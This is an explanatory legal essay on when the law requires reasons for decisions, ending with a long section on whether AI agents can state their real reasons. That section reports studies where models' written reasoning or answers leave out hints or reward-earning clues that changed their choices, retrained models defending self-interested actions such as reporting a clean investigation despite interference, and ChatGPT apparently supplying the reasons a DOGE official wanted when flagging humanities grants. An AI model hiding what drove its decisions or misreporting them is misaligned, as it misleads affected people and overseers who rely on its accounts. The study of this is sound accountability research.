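
The law often requires reasons for a small loss but not for a severe one. A jury can convict someone of murder without explanation, while a bank that refuses someone a credit card must give its main reasons.

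These decisions differ in many other ways, so something else might outweigh the stakes in the jury's case. But the law also treats people differently when they have much the same at stake. Nebraska's parole board had to tell a prisoner how he fell short of qualifying for parole, while Connecticut's board of pardons could refuse to shorten a life sentence without saying why. A state university that lets a teacher go owes him reasons only if its rules protect his job, although he loses the same salary either way.

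In business lending, the rule runs against the stakes, since large companies have a weaker right to reasons than consumers do.

Lawmakers do sometimes require reasons only for decisions above a certain size. American procurement officials had to give reasons for awarding certain government contracts without competition, but only if the contracts were worth more than a set amount. *Empty Reasons* (Stiglitz 2025) compared how awards changed above and below that threshold, and found that the requirement made officials substantially more likely to open contracts to competition. It also found that sophisticated entities sorted themselves around the threshold, which suggests that they cared about the requirement. A financial threshold is easy to apply, but people can arrange their affairs to avoid it. This one also measures what the public stands to lose, rather than what any individual does.

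High stakes can also affect how much a decision-maker has to say. In Canada, reasons must reflect how severely a decision may harm someone. Elsewhere, brief reasons may be enough even when the stakes are high, as the Privy Council's *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024) shows. Pan, a Chinese engineer, had lived in Trinidad and Tobago since 2006. After he was charged with fraud, a minister used a standard form to order his deportation. The form set out the paragraphs of the Immigration Act that applied to him, including one on people likely to be "undesirable", but not the facts behind them. The Privy Council held that these reasons were adequate.

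### Discretion

When a decision-maker has wide discretion, outsiders can infer little from the result, so reasons are more useful. Rabin's *Job Security and Due Process* (1976) proposed requiring reasons as a way to monitor officials' discretion over public employees' jobs. Rabin argued that the Supreme Court had set too high a threshold for protecting those jobs because the Court assumed that the main purpose of procedure was accuracy and that only a hearing could secure it.

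The law often doesn't require reasons from the people with the most discretion, including trustees, the justices who choose the Supreme Court's cases, and Connecticut's board of pardons. But less discretion doesn't always mean a stronger duty to give reasons. Courts expect long explanations from agencies that write regulations, even though those agencies have a wide choice of policy. Jurors have to apply a legal definition of the crime, and they give no explanation.

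Reasons may be most useful when discretion is neither very narrow nor very wide. When a fixed rule requires a refusal, the rule is usually explanation enough. If an official may refuse for any reason at all, nobody can show that the stated reason was insufficient. Between these extremes, the official has a choice, but the law sets out which considerations should count. *The Death of Administrative Law* (Froomkin 2023) describes American administrative law this way. Congress leaves decisions to agencies because of their expertise, and the duty to give reasons ties them to the considerations that Congress made relevant. On this account, whether the law identifies the relevant considerations matters more than how much discretion remains.

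### Power

Trustees and benefit-plan administrators are fiduciaries who control money that other people may depend on. A relative hoping for money from a family trust has, if anything, less power than an employee claiming under a written plan. Yet the law requires the administrator to give specific reasons, while trustees may give none.

The power criterion works better for business lending. A large company can usually bargain with a lender or go to another, and it has a weaker right to reasons than a consumer does. But employers have far more power than most job applicants and can usually reject them without explanation.

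Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that the more authority an institution gets from the public, the less it needs to give reasons, perhaps because reasons partly substitute for election. This fits the United States, where Congress doesn't have to explain its laws but courts and agencies usually explain their decisions. It fits less well in the European Union, where lawmakers must state reasons for legislation, and in England, where elected councillors sometimes have to explain why they rejected the advice of unelected officers. It also doesn't explain why lenders and trustees, who are both unelected, have different duties.

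Stakes, discretion and power don't explain when American law demands reasons, even in combination. The law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing someone a credit card, but it generally doesn't require an employer to give reasons for rejecting a job applicant. The job applicant usually has more at stake and less power than the credit applicant, while employers and lenders have similar freedom to choose their own standards. A rule that demanded reasons when stakes were high and power was unequal would therefore favour the job applicant, however it treated discretion.

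### Standards and reviewers

Whether a standard limits the grounds for a decision explains many of these contrasts. Nebraska's statute listed the grounds for refusing parole, while Connecticut's statute set no criteria for shortening a sentence. The same difference separates tenured teachers from untenured ones, and administrators who apply a plan's written terms from trustees who choose between relatives. It also separates Lisa Cook, whom the President could remove from the Federal Reserve only for cause, from the trade commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, whom he could remove at will.

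Almost every decision has some legal limits, so the criterion is useful only if it requires a standard that defines what counts as a good enough reason, not just one that rules out a few bad ones. Lenders are then a clear exception.

The law is also more likely to require reasons if a court or other body can act on them. In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court said that English councils apparently had to explain refusals of planning permission because applicants could appeal against them. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision* quotes English appeal judges making a similar argument about trial courts. A losing party given no reasons can't tell whether the judge made a mistake, so the lack of reasons can itself be a ground of appeal.

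But as Daly pointed out, reviewability predicts more duties to give reasons than English law imposes, because courts in England can review almost every administrative decision. In the United States, it fails to predict the duty in section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which an agency may owe someone a brief explanation that no court will review.

Deeks describes another kind of reason-giving that doesn't depend on courts. American officials often write reasons for classified national security decisions, sometimes because a statute requires them to. The readers include later administrations and the officials who carry out the decisions. We could widen the criterion to cover anyone who can use the reasons, including a loan applicant who spots an error in their file. But a trust beneficiary might spot an error too, so the wider criterion would no longer explain why trustees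 don't have to give reasons.

Combined with a legal standard, the narrower version correctly predicts that the law requires reasons for prison sentences, parole refusals, welfare cuts and denied benefit claims. It also correctly predicts that the Connecticut board, the university, the trustees and the Supreme Court when it chooses its cases need not give reasons. It fits the uncertainty about the patent office too, since the office's discretionary refusals have no clear standard and no ordinary appeal, but it may still owe brief grounds under section 555(e).

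The criteria mainly fail to predict the law on juries, lenders and automated decisions in the EU. A jury applies a legal standard and an appeals court can overturn a conviction, so both criteria wrongly predict that juries must give reasons. Neither predicts that a phone company in the EU has to explain why its software turned down a customer.

### Singling out, departures and suspicion

Other criteria, such as whether a decision singles out a particular person, explain some of the remaining cases. Lenders usually have to explain closing one person's account, but not changing every account of the same type. The pattern doesn't hold for government. Agencies must explain regulations that apply to everybody, but the university that singled out David Roth, the untenured teacher, didn't have to give him reasons.

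Decision-makers often have to explain why they departed from advice or past practice, even where they wouldn't have to explain following it. English councillors may have to explain why they overruled their planning officers, and American agencies why they changed their policy. But a departure isn't enough by itself to create a duty to give reasons. Connecticut's pardons board usually agreed to shorten life sentences, yet it didn't have to give a prisoner reasons when it refused.

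Evidence of a forbidden motive matters most in fields where decision-makers normally don't have to give reasons. When there is such evidence, employers must answer a discrimination claim and, in most American courts, lawyers must explain why they struck a juror. Sentencing judges and welfare officials must give reasons whether or not anyone suspects them of bias, so evidence of a forbidden motive doesn't explain their duties.

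### The cost of explaining

The burden of giving reasons explains some exemptions that would otherwise look arbitrary, such as the one for trial judges' rulings on objections. In *Pan*, the Privy Council considered a statute that let anyone harmed by an official decision request reasons. It held that the statute didn't oblige officials to provide them, because a universal duty could "cause chaos in routine administrative decision-making".

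Giving reasons has drawbacks besides the time and money it takes. Cohen (2015), in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, argues that giving reasons can conflict with sincerity and clear guidance as well as efficiency. Stiglitz's secondary results suggest that the procurement requirement also reduced the number of contracts officials awarded.

Making many decisions doesn't always exempt a decision-maker from giving reasons. Lenders must give reasons to every consumer they refuse, while the Londonderry trustees, who had far fewer people to consider, didn't have to explain their choices. Lenders can comply easily by taking a few factors from a scorecard or checklist, whereas trustees might have to describe a family quarrel or one relative's drinking. But a benefit plan may have to discuss equally sensitive medical facts, and the law still requires it to explain its decision to the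 claimant. The burden of giving reasons seems to affect how much a decision-maker must say more consistently than whether they must say anything.

### Three conditions for an explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, combined several of these ideas. To work out what the law should expect of AI systems, they first asked when society expects people to explain themselves. They identified three conditions:

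- The decision affects someone other than the decision-maker. An investor who loses their own money owes nobody an explanation, but one who loses a client's money may owe the client one.
- There is some value in knowing whether the decision was wrong, usually because someone can obtain compensation or improve future decisions. A casino gains nothing from asking a roulette player to explain a winning bet.
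- There is some reason to suspect an error. The decision-maker may have used irrelevant information, such as a surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The result may be hard to understand, or the decision-maker may have a motive to abuse their position.

These conditions resemble the rules for bringing a lawsuit in the United States. A claimant must show an injury that the court can remedy and usually must present some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the conditions as matters of degree. Strong suspicion may justify asking for an explanation of a minor harm, and less suspicion may be enough when the harm is serious and a court could easily remedy it.

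The second condition explains why some defendants' reasons are irrelevant. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer may have to compensate someone injured by a badly designed product, however carefully it chose the design. Its reasons can't change the result, so the injured person doesn't need them to win. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Roth*, since the university could decline to rehire Roth for almost any reason.

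The first condition rules out very little, because nearly all the decisions in the table affect someone else. It also doesn't explain divorce, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues use as an example. Spouses once had to prove a wrong such as adultery or desertion, but since 1969 American states have adopted laws that let couples divorce without giving a specific explanation, even though divorce still affects both spouses and often their children. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute the change to new attitudes to privacy and autonomy, which are not among their three conditions.

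The third condition fits discrimination claims but not lending, because a lender must explain every refusal, even when nothing looks wrong. It would fit better if it included suspicion of a whole class of decisions, since Congress required reasons from lenders partly because it distrusted them as a group. Doshi-Velez and colleagues allow for this kind of distrust. They give the example of company directors, and say society may want explanations from them even for decisions that appear proper. But Delaware courts presume that directors acted properly when they make ordinary business decisions. We can therefore predict little from the condition until we know whom lawmakers distrusted.

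A convicted defendant who can point to weak evidence meets all three conditions but still gets no reasons from the jury. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for this. Jurors who had to defend their verdict in public might prefer a popular result to a legally correct one, and arguments about their reasoning could burden the courts and weaken confidence in trials. Lippke (2009) argues in *The Case for Reasoned Criminal Trial Verdicts* that juries should have to publish their reasons, because this would help defendants make sure that the court respected their procedural rights and because flawed reasons could be grounds for an appeal. If he is right, the jury exception is a mistake in the law, but the three conditions still don't predict it.

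Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that no single condition is decisive, and they list several other influences on the law, including moral norms, cost and "a degree of historical accident". Their account describes the existing law reasonably well, but because the conditions can have different weights in different fields, it is hard to find a case that would disprove it.

### Accident and political compromise

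In English planning law, historical accident has produced duties to give reasons that don't match the stakes. In 2013 the government abolished councils' duty to summarise their reasons for granting permission. But since 2014, an individual council officer who grants permission has had to record the reasons and any alternatives they rejected. An officer who approves a small extension must write down why, while councillors who approve a housing estate often don't have to give reasons of their own. In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath wrote that the rules had developed "piecemeal and without any apparent pretence of overall coherence".

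Another explanation is that legislatures impose these duties through political compromise, which plausibly explains why American lenders and landlords face different rules. Either could refuse someone because of race, and losing a home is usually worse than being refused a credit card. Yet a lender must give specific reasons for every consumer refusal, while a landlord who doesn't use a consumer report generally need not explain a rejection. None of the criteria explains this difference, which more likely reflects which complaints Congress chose to address in the 1970s.

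Political compromise explains judge-made rules less well than it explains statutes. The judges in *Greenholtz*, *Doody* and *Beloved Wilkes* asked what limited the decision and what a court could do about it, rather than how to divide benefits between interest groups. That may be why standards and review predict constitutional and common-law duties better than statutory ones. Even in statutes, compromise mainly explains why a duty has a particular threshold or exemption, and someone must still have had an argument for imposing the duty.

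### Does review create the duty, or the duty create review?

The link could also run the other way, from reasons to judicial review. Martin Shapiro's *The Giving Reasons Requirement* (2002), first published in 1992, traces how the American duty to give reasons grew into a duty to produce a record, which courts then used to review the substance of decisions. In a remark that Deeks quotes, Shapiro wrote that "once a judge has a record, anything is possible." He used this American history to predict what would happen in Europe, where the treaties already required reasons.

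Trust law supports his point, because the trustees' silence in *Beloved Wilkes* helped protect their decision from review. But *Doody* shows that the power to review decisions can also lead courts to require reasons. Courts could already review the Home Secretary's decisions, and the judges required reasons to make that power effective.

If a court can't review a decision because nobody knows the reasons for it, the lack of review is a poor argument for withholding them. The argument is stronger when a legislature has deliberately barred review, as Congress did for the patent office's refusals. Even then, the legislature may have wanted to prevent appeals without excusing the office from giving reasons.

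## Can an AI agent state the real reasons for what it did?

An AI agent can almost always produce a reason for what it did, but experiments show that the stated reason often leaves out something that changed the outcome. How much this matters in law depends on the doctrine. Some doctrines ask for the decision-maker's actual grounds:

- Under Regulation B, a lender's notice must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.
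- Under *Chenery* and *Department of Commerce*, a federal agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time, and those grounds must be genuine.
- Under EU data protection law, an organisation must explain the procedure it actually applied to a person's data.

Others accept any lawful reason that could support the decision:

- Courts uphold most economic legislation if they can think of a legitimate purpose for it, whatever the legislators had in mind.
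- Police may stop a driver who has broken a traffic law even if they really want to look for drugs, as the US Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996).
- A Delaware company's ordinary business decision stands if it could have had a rational purpose.
- A conviction stands if a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

Discrimination law combines the two approaches. *Purkett* lets a lawyer defend a jury strike with any neutral reason, however silly, but the judge must then decide whether it was the real reason.

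A language model can easily give a lawful and plausible reason. To satisfy Regulation B or the EU rule, the reason must also be faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what produced the decision.

### How a language model produces a reason

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. An agent acts when the model writes a command in this way, such as an order for goods, and other software carries it out.

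Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders from the first of four nearly identical suppliers on a list. When a manager asks why, the model generates new text, perhaps that this supplier offered the best warranty. The calculations behind this answer can draw on traces of the calculations behind the order, but nothing guarantees that they do.

Training does not solve the problem, because it rewards plausible explanations more reliably than accurate ones. Models learn to write explanations from examples that people wrote, and then from ratings of their own answers. Someone rating the purchasing agent's explanation can check that it is clear and that the warranty exists, but normally can't see whether the agent chose the supplier because of its place on the list.

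Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is better evidence of a model's reasons than a later explanation, because the model's next steps depend partly on it, and on a hard problem the model may need the written steps to reach the answer. But the order in which the suppliers are listed could still affect the choice directly, or affect which of their merits the reasoning mentions.

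### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe a model's real reason for an answer, so they introduce a possible influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study published by the AI company Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers or a file label that revealed the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers adjusted their figures for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

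In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model in six settings where following a planted clue earned a reward even if the clue pointed to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the clue almost every time. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the clue in fewer than 2% of cases.

*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the hint tests to models from several developers and found higher rates, but they depended on how the reasoning was judged. Another language model counted 69.7% of cases as faithful, while an automated method based partly on keywords counted 82.6%. The gap was largest for hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, where the language model's figure was 43 percentage points lower. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an admission, since reasoning can mention the professor's view in passing without acknowledging that it settled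 the answer.

Models were also much more likely to mention a hint in their reasoning than in their answer to the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword analysis found that 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning acknowledged it in 93% of cases and its answers in none. Keyword counts are crude, but that can't entirely explain gaps this large.

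The gap matters in law because the person affected usually receives only the answer. In *D.K. v. United Behavioral Health*, the insurer's internal notes could not make up for its inadequate letters. If a company's agent leaves the decisive factor out of a letter, the company might face the same problem, even if it kept the full reasoning on file.

The studies that found faithfulness of 25% or 39% in 2025 and at least 70% in 2026 used different models and judges, so they don't show that faithfulness rose. A 2025 study by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues is better evidence of a difference between models, because it applied one test to all of them. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both and justified each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, and Claude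 3.7 Sonnet on only 0.04% when it reasoned first. The same version of Claude did badly on the hint test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can still often fail to mention what influenced it.

All of these tests use short questions, usually with a single planted influence. An agent that spends hours reading documents and messages can be influenced by many things at once, and a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that it would report the most important influences.

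### How training and instructions change the reasons

Developers and deployers can also change the kind of reason a model gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested this on three fairly small models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B). They gave one version of each model some further training (fine-tuning) on rules of thumb about fairness drawn from online discussions, and trained another version on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. The models then had to choose an action in a dilemma and justify it. In one set of dilemmas, the model took the role of an administrator who discovered that favouritism had decided an appointment.

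Two of the researchers classified a sample of the justifications without knowing which version had written them. The original LLaMA cited safety rules or professional boundaries in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. After LLaMA was trained on the reversed rules, 85% of its justifications appealed to self-interest, often the need to protect a reputation. Pixtral shifted to self-interest in about 65% of cases, though many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its justifications were still moral.

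Instructions had just as strong an effect. An added instruction stressing honesty and fairness led all three versions of LLaMA to give moral justifications every time, including the one trained on the reversed rules. A negative instruction made the original LLaMA appeal to self-interest in 85% of cases. Each of these percentages comes from only about 20 answers, but the differences are large.

The study does not show that the justifications were unfaithful, because retraining also changed what the models did. For example, the retrained LLaMA chose to say that an investigation had found no problems when executives had interfered, and a self-interested justification may have described that choice accurately. Nguyen and colleagues leave the question open because they think accountability depends on the account someone gives, not on processes nobody can observe. That view would be enough for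 a doctrine like the business judgment rule, but a lender that adopted it would violate Regulation B.

The results also mean that a company can influence an agent's explanations through the instructions it writes. If a company tells its agent to be fair and the agent then cites fairness to justify a refusal, the justification may reflect the instruction more than the actual reason for the refusal.

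### Do people report their reasons accurately?

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

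Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton (2007) ran a study that is closer to the law. They asked students and lawyers to act as the prosecutor in the trial of a black defendant and strike one of two potential jurors. Every participant read the same two descriptions, but the researchers varied which juror was black. Participants were more likely to strike the black juror, yet they rarely mentioned race and instead cited something else in the description. Under *Purkett*, most of those explanations would pass the second step.

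In both experiments, as in the hint tests, researchers vary something irrelevant and see whether people mention it. We can't compare the rates directly, because choosing stockings is very different from answering an exam question. But if unfaithfulness were a good enough reason to ignore models' explanations of their decisions, courts would have to ignore a good deal of human testimony too.

Some of the law's ways of dealing with people who misreport their reasons don't carry over to models. An official who lies about a decision risks punishment, and may have told colleagues the truth in emails, as happened with the census question. Threatening a model with punishment makes little sense, though a court can penalise the company that deploys it. But a model's decision is easier to rerun with one fact changed than a prosecutor's.

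### Looking inside the model

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. Courts struggle to follow expert decisions, so they check procedures and often ask only whether a decision was plausible. Caputo's main proposals, such as a dossier recording the purpose, testing, monitoring and version of each AI system an agency uses, could work with existing technology. Caputo also raises "a more speculative possibility" that advances in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and related fields may eventually let reviewers verify an agency's reasoning in ways impossible with human officials.

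The contrast with human officials is partly legal. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached a decision, just as they could not question a judge. That rule protects the decision-maker's independence, so it would be hard to justify for software, although a supplier might claim that the model's workings are a trade secret.

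Current methods support Caputo's claim to a limited extent. One method, probing, uses a model's internal activity to predict what the model will do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study in which probes showed that models sometimes settled on an answer early and kept producing reasoning that no longer affected it. No court could find this out about an official. But a probe can show when a model settled on an answer without showing why.

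In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that goes further by tracing how features inside a model affect one another and the output. The researchers used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers could show from the pathways they had traced that it had not used that method.

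They also reported that the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours of work. The tools may have improved since then, but a reviewer would still need to know how much a trace left out before relying on it as evidence of an agent's reasons, especially if the agent had read hundreds of pages.

Many legal questions can be tested more simply. To find out whether the order of the list affected the purchasing agent's choice, an investigator could shuffle the list, run the agent many times and count how often its choice changed. Lenders' Shapley-based notices rely on a similar idea. The investigator would need everything the agent had read and the same version of the model, and Caputo's dossier would help with the model version. The test can miss a factor if another one would have produced the same result.

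### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may persuade the person who receives it even if it is useless to them. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect the people on both sides as responsible agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that the first three depend largely on how the duty to give reasons affects a human decision-maker, who has a reputation to protect. A model that has finished training has no reputation to protect, and explaining a decision it has already made does not improve that decision.

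Explanations from AI systems can still serve the fourth purpose, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues regard this as a danger, because a company could use fluent explanations to win trust its system doesn't deserve, or to manipulate people. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do the recipient more harm than good.

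*Follow the Norm* gives some support to this worry. On a larger set of test questions, 63.4% of the answers from the LLaMA model trained on reversed rules were wrong by the original standards but internally consistent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a clear and consistent defence of a harmful action is harder to contest than a muddled one, because readers can at least tell from a muddled one that something is wrong.

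The argument is less convincing when reasons are meant to help people challenge decisions. A loan applicant can use the stated reason to correct a mistake in their file, whether a person or a model made the decision. For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful, but it doesn't have to influence the decision-maker. A duty to explain can also make a company's staff more careful even when a model makes the individual decisions, because they choose the system, test it and can replace it if they can't defend its results.

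### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created, chose which grants to end. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in the grants.

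McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, describes Fox's method in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, explaining that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. DOGE ended 1,057 grants that it had identified as related to DEI.

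The grantees received a standard letter that gave different reasons. One version said that the endowment was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, whose typed signature was on the letters, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He had asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and his colleague refused.

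Judge McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on 7 May 2026, as ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported. She held that they violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had written the question, and the government could not name one grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer.

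She did not rule on whether machine-written reasons can satisfy an agency's duty to explain, because she did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Her earlier ruling in the same litigation, from December 2025, is closer to the question. She found that the government's 27-document record of its decision was incomplete because it did not show how anyone had chosen the grants. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and ChatGPT's role became known. Under that ruling, an agency that uses a model to make its choices may have to disclose the questions it asked the model and the answers it received.

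McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons it inferred Fox wanted. Nobody had to prove this, or show whether ChatGPT's text reflected its own processing, because Fox had adopted the rationales, acted on them, and testified that he agreed with several. He said, for example, that a film about a massacre of black Americans in Louisiana counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

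Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Caputo, so courts will probably soon have to decide whether an official can sign reasons that a model wrote. *Anderson v. Bessemer City* suggests that having someone else draft the reasons does not by itself invalidate them, since the Supreme Court treated findings written by the winning side's lawyer as the judge's own. But that judge had already decided the case and outlined his reasons. An official who simply accepts a model's recommendation and explanation may have no other reasons to give, and a court that wanted the real reasons would have to ask whether the explanation accurately described how the model reached its recommendation.

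## Would the law's criteria give coherent rules for AI agents?

The law's criteria give clear answers for many of the things AI agents do, as long as the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the agent. For example, an agent that recommends stopping someone's benefit applies a legal standard, and an official or a court can correct its mistakes, so the recipient should get reasons. The criteria work less well for lending, where Congress imposed a duty to explain that the criteria don't predict. They also don't account for the harm that a widely used agent can do by turning the same person away everywhere.

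### Who owes the reasons, and to whom

An AI agent can't owe anyone reasons, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars would amend the law to place duties on AI systems directly. Placing a duty to explain on the agent would add little, because the agent has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, while the company that deploys it can change its instructions or stop using it. An agent may draft a bank's explanation, as a clerk may draft its letters, but the bank has to answer for it. Judge McMahon took a similar view in the humanities grants case, when she refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for its own choices.

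Sometimes the deployer doesn't know enough to explain a decision. In *SCHUFA*, the lender couldn't account for a credit score that another company had calculated. Utah's acne pilot avoids this problem because one company, Nolla Health, runs both the AI and the service for patients. Nolla's agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) makes it fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

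Utah may extend responsibility to developers. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law on medical AI that the state's AI office published in November 2026. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat everyone who controls the system, including the developer, as a health care provider. An injured patient could recover full damages from any of them. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a simpler model law, under which the state would license the company behind the AI as the provider (Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026)).

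Having several possible defendants helps a patient seek compensation, but it could make it harder for her to get an explanation. Three companies might give her three different accounts, or each might refer her to the others. It would be better if only the deployer owed her reasons, and the developer owed the deployer the information needed to give those reasons.

The reasons may be for the agent's principal, an outsider whom the decision affects, or an overseer such as a regulator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Suppose the agent declines a journalist's request for an interview. The research leader wants to know whether it followed her priorities. The journalist wants to know whether to try again next month, and the university may want to check that the reply didn't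 reveal unpublished results. One explanation is unlikely to serve all three, and the journalist has no obvious right to an explanation.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews what scholars in several fields mean by accountability. On one view it discusses, people owe answers to those with "a legitimate claim" in their work, and giving an account has three phases: providing information, debating it, and passing judgment. The law's criteria help to decide whose claim is legitimate. But most duties to give reasons cover only the first phase, and a loan applicant who doesn't understand a letter has no right to ask questions about it. An agent could answer such questions cheaply at any hour, but its answers would be new text and might not match what produced the decision. The rule in *Chenery* suggests a sensible limit: the deployer may use later answers to clarify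 the original reasons but not to add to them.

### Six decisions

The table shows what the criteria recommend for six things an agent might do. Current law requires only some of what they recommend.

| Action | What the affected person gets | What the principal or overseer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | The main reasons, within 30 days | The full record, if a regulator asks |
| Recommending that a benefit be stopped | The standard and the evidence, before payments stop, then reasons for the final decision | The same reasons and evidence, before the official decides |
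| Prescribing an acne treatment | Risks and alternatives beforehand, and reasons for a refusal | The basis for each prescription that a physician reviews |
| Choosing a client's investments | Not applicable, since the client is the principal | Reasons for the strategy beforehand, and for exceptions as they arise |
| Rejecting another firm's offer | Usually nothing | Reasons on request |
| Departing irreversibly from instructions | Depends on the action | Full reasons, before the agent acts |

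### A loan and a benefit

A bank that uses an agent to assess loan applications has the same duty to give reasons as any other lender, and an agent that talks to customers can trigger that duty by accident. If someone mentions their salary and the agent replies that they wouldn't qualify for a loan, the bank probably has to send a notice, as it would if an employee had said so by phone. The bank must also find out which facts the agent relied on. An agent that has read six months of bank statements has no scorecard showing this, so the bank would need to rerun the decision with different facts and see what changes. If the bank can't identify the main factors, it can't comply and should use a simpler system.

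The welfare benefit is a simpler case. Suppose a city's agent recommends ending a man's welfare payments because his bank account receives $900 a month in undeclared wages. The wages belong to his sister, who shares the account. He can correct the mistake if the city tells him the amount, the account and the income limit before it stops paying. If the city tells him only that a system found him ineligible, he won't know what to correct.

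The official who makes the final decision needs the same information, because a bare recommendation gives them nothing to check. It is harder to say what the official should have to write. English councillors may have to explain why they rejected their officers' advice, but usually don't have to explain why they followed it. A similar rule here would give officials an incentive to agree with the agent, because disagreeing would mean extra work.

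People who review an AI's output may already have reasons to agree with it. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Utah's draft law would add legal protection for clinicians who follow an AI. It would presume that they acted properly unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. An official should therefore have to record what they checked, whether they accept the agent's recommendation or reject it.

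### The Utah acne pilot

Adults in Utah can use Nolla's app to get an acne prescription without seeing a doctor. They answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a set of preapproved topical treatments. The pilot ends in October 2027.

The Utah pilot has three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different timetable, with daily reviews in the second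 stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The criteria don't clearly entitle a patient to reasons when an app prescribes her an acne treatment. The medical standard of care limits what the app may prescribe, but she asked for treatment and can decline to use what it prescribes. The law of informed consent helps her more, because it generally entitles patients to hear about significant risks and alternatives before they agree to a treatment. If the app refuses to prescribe, she has a better claim to reasons, because her next step depends on them. She should see a dermatologist if her acne is too severe for the app, but she only needs to repeat the scan if it was blurred.

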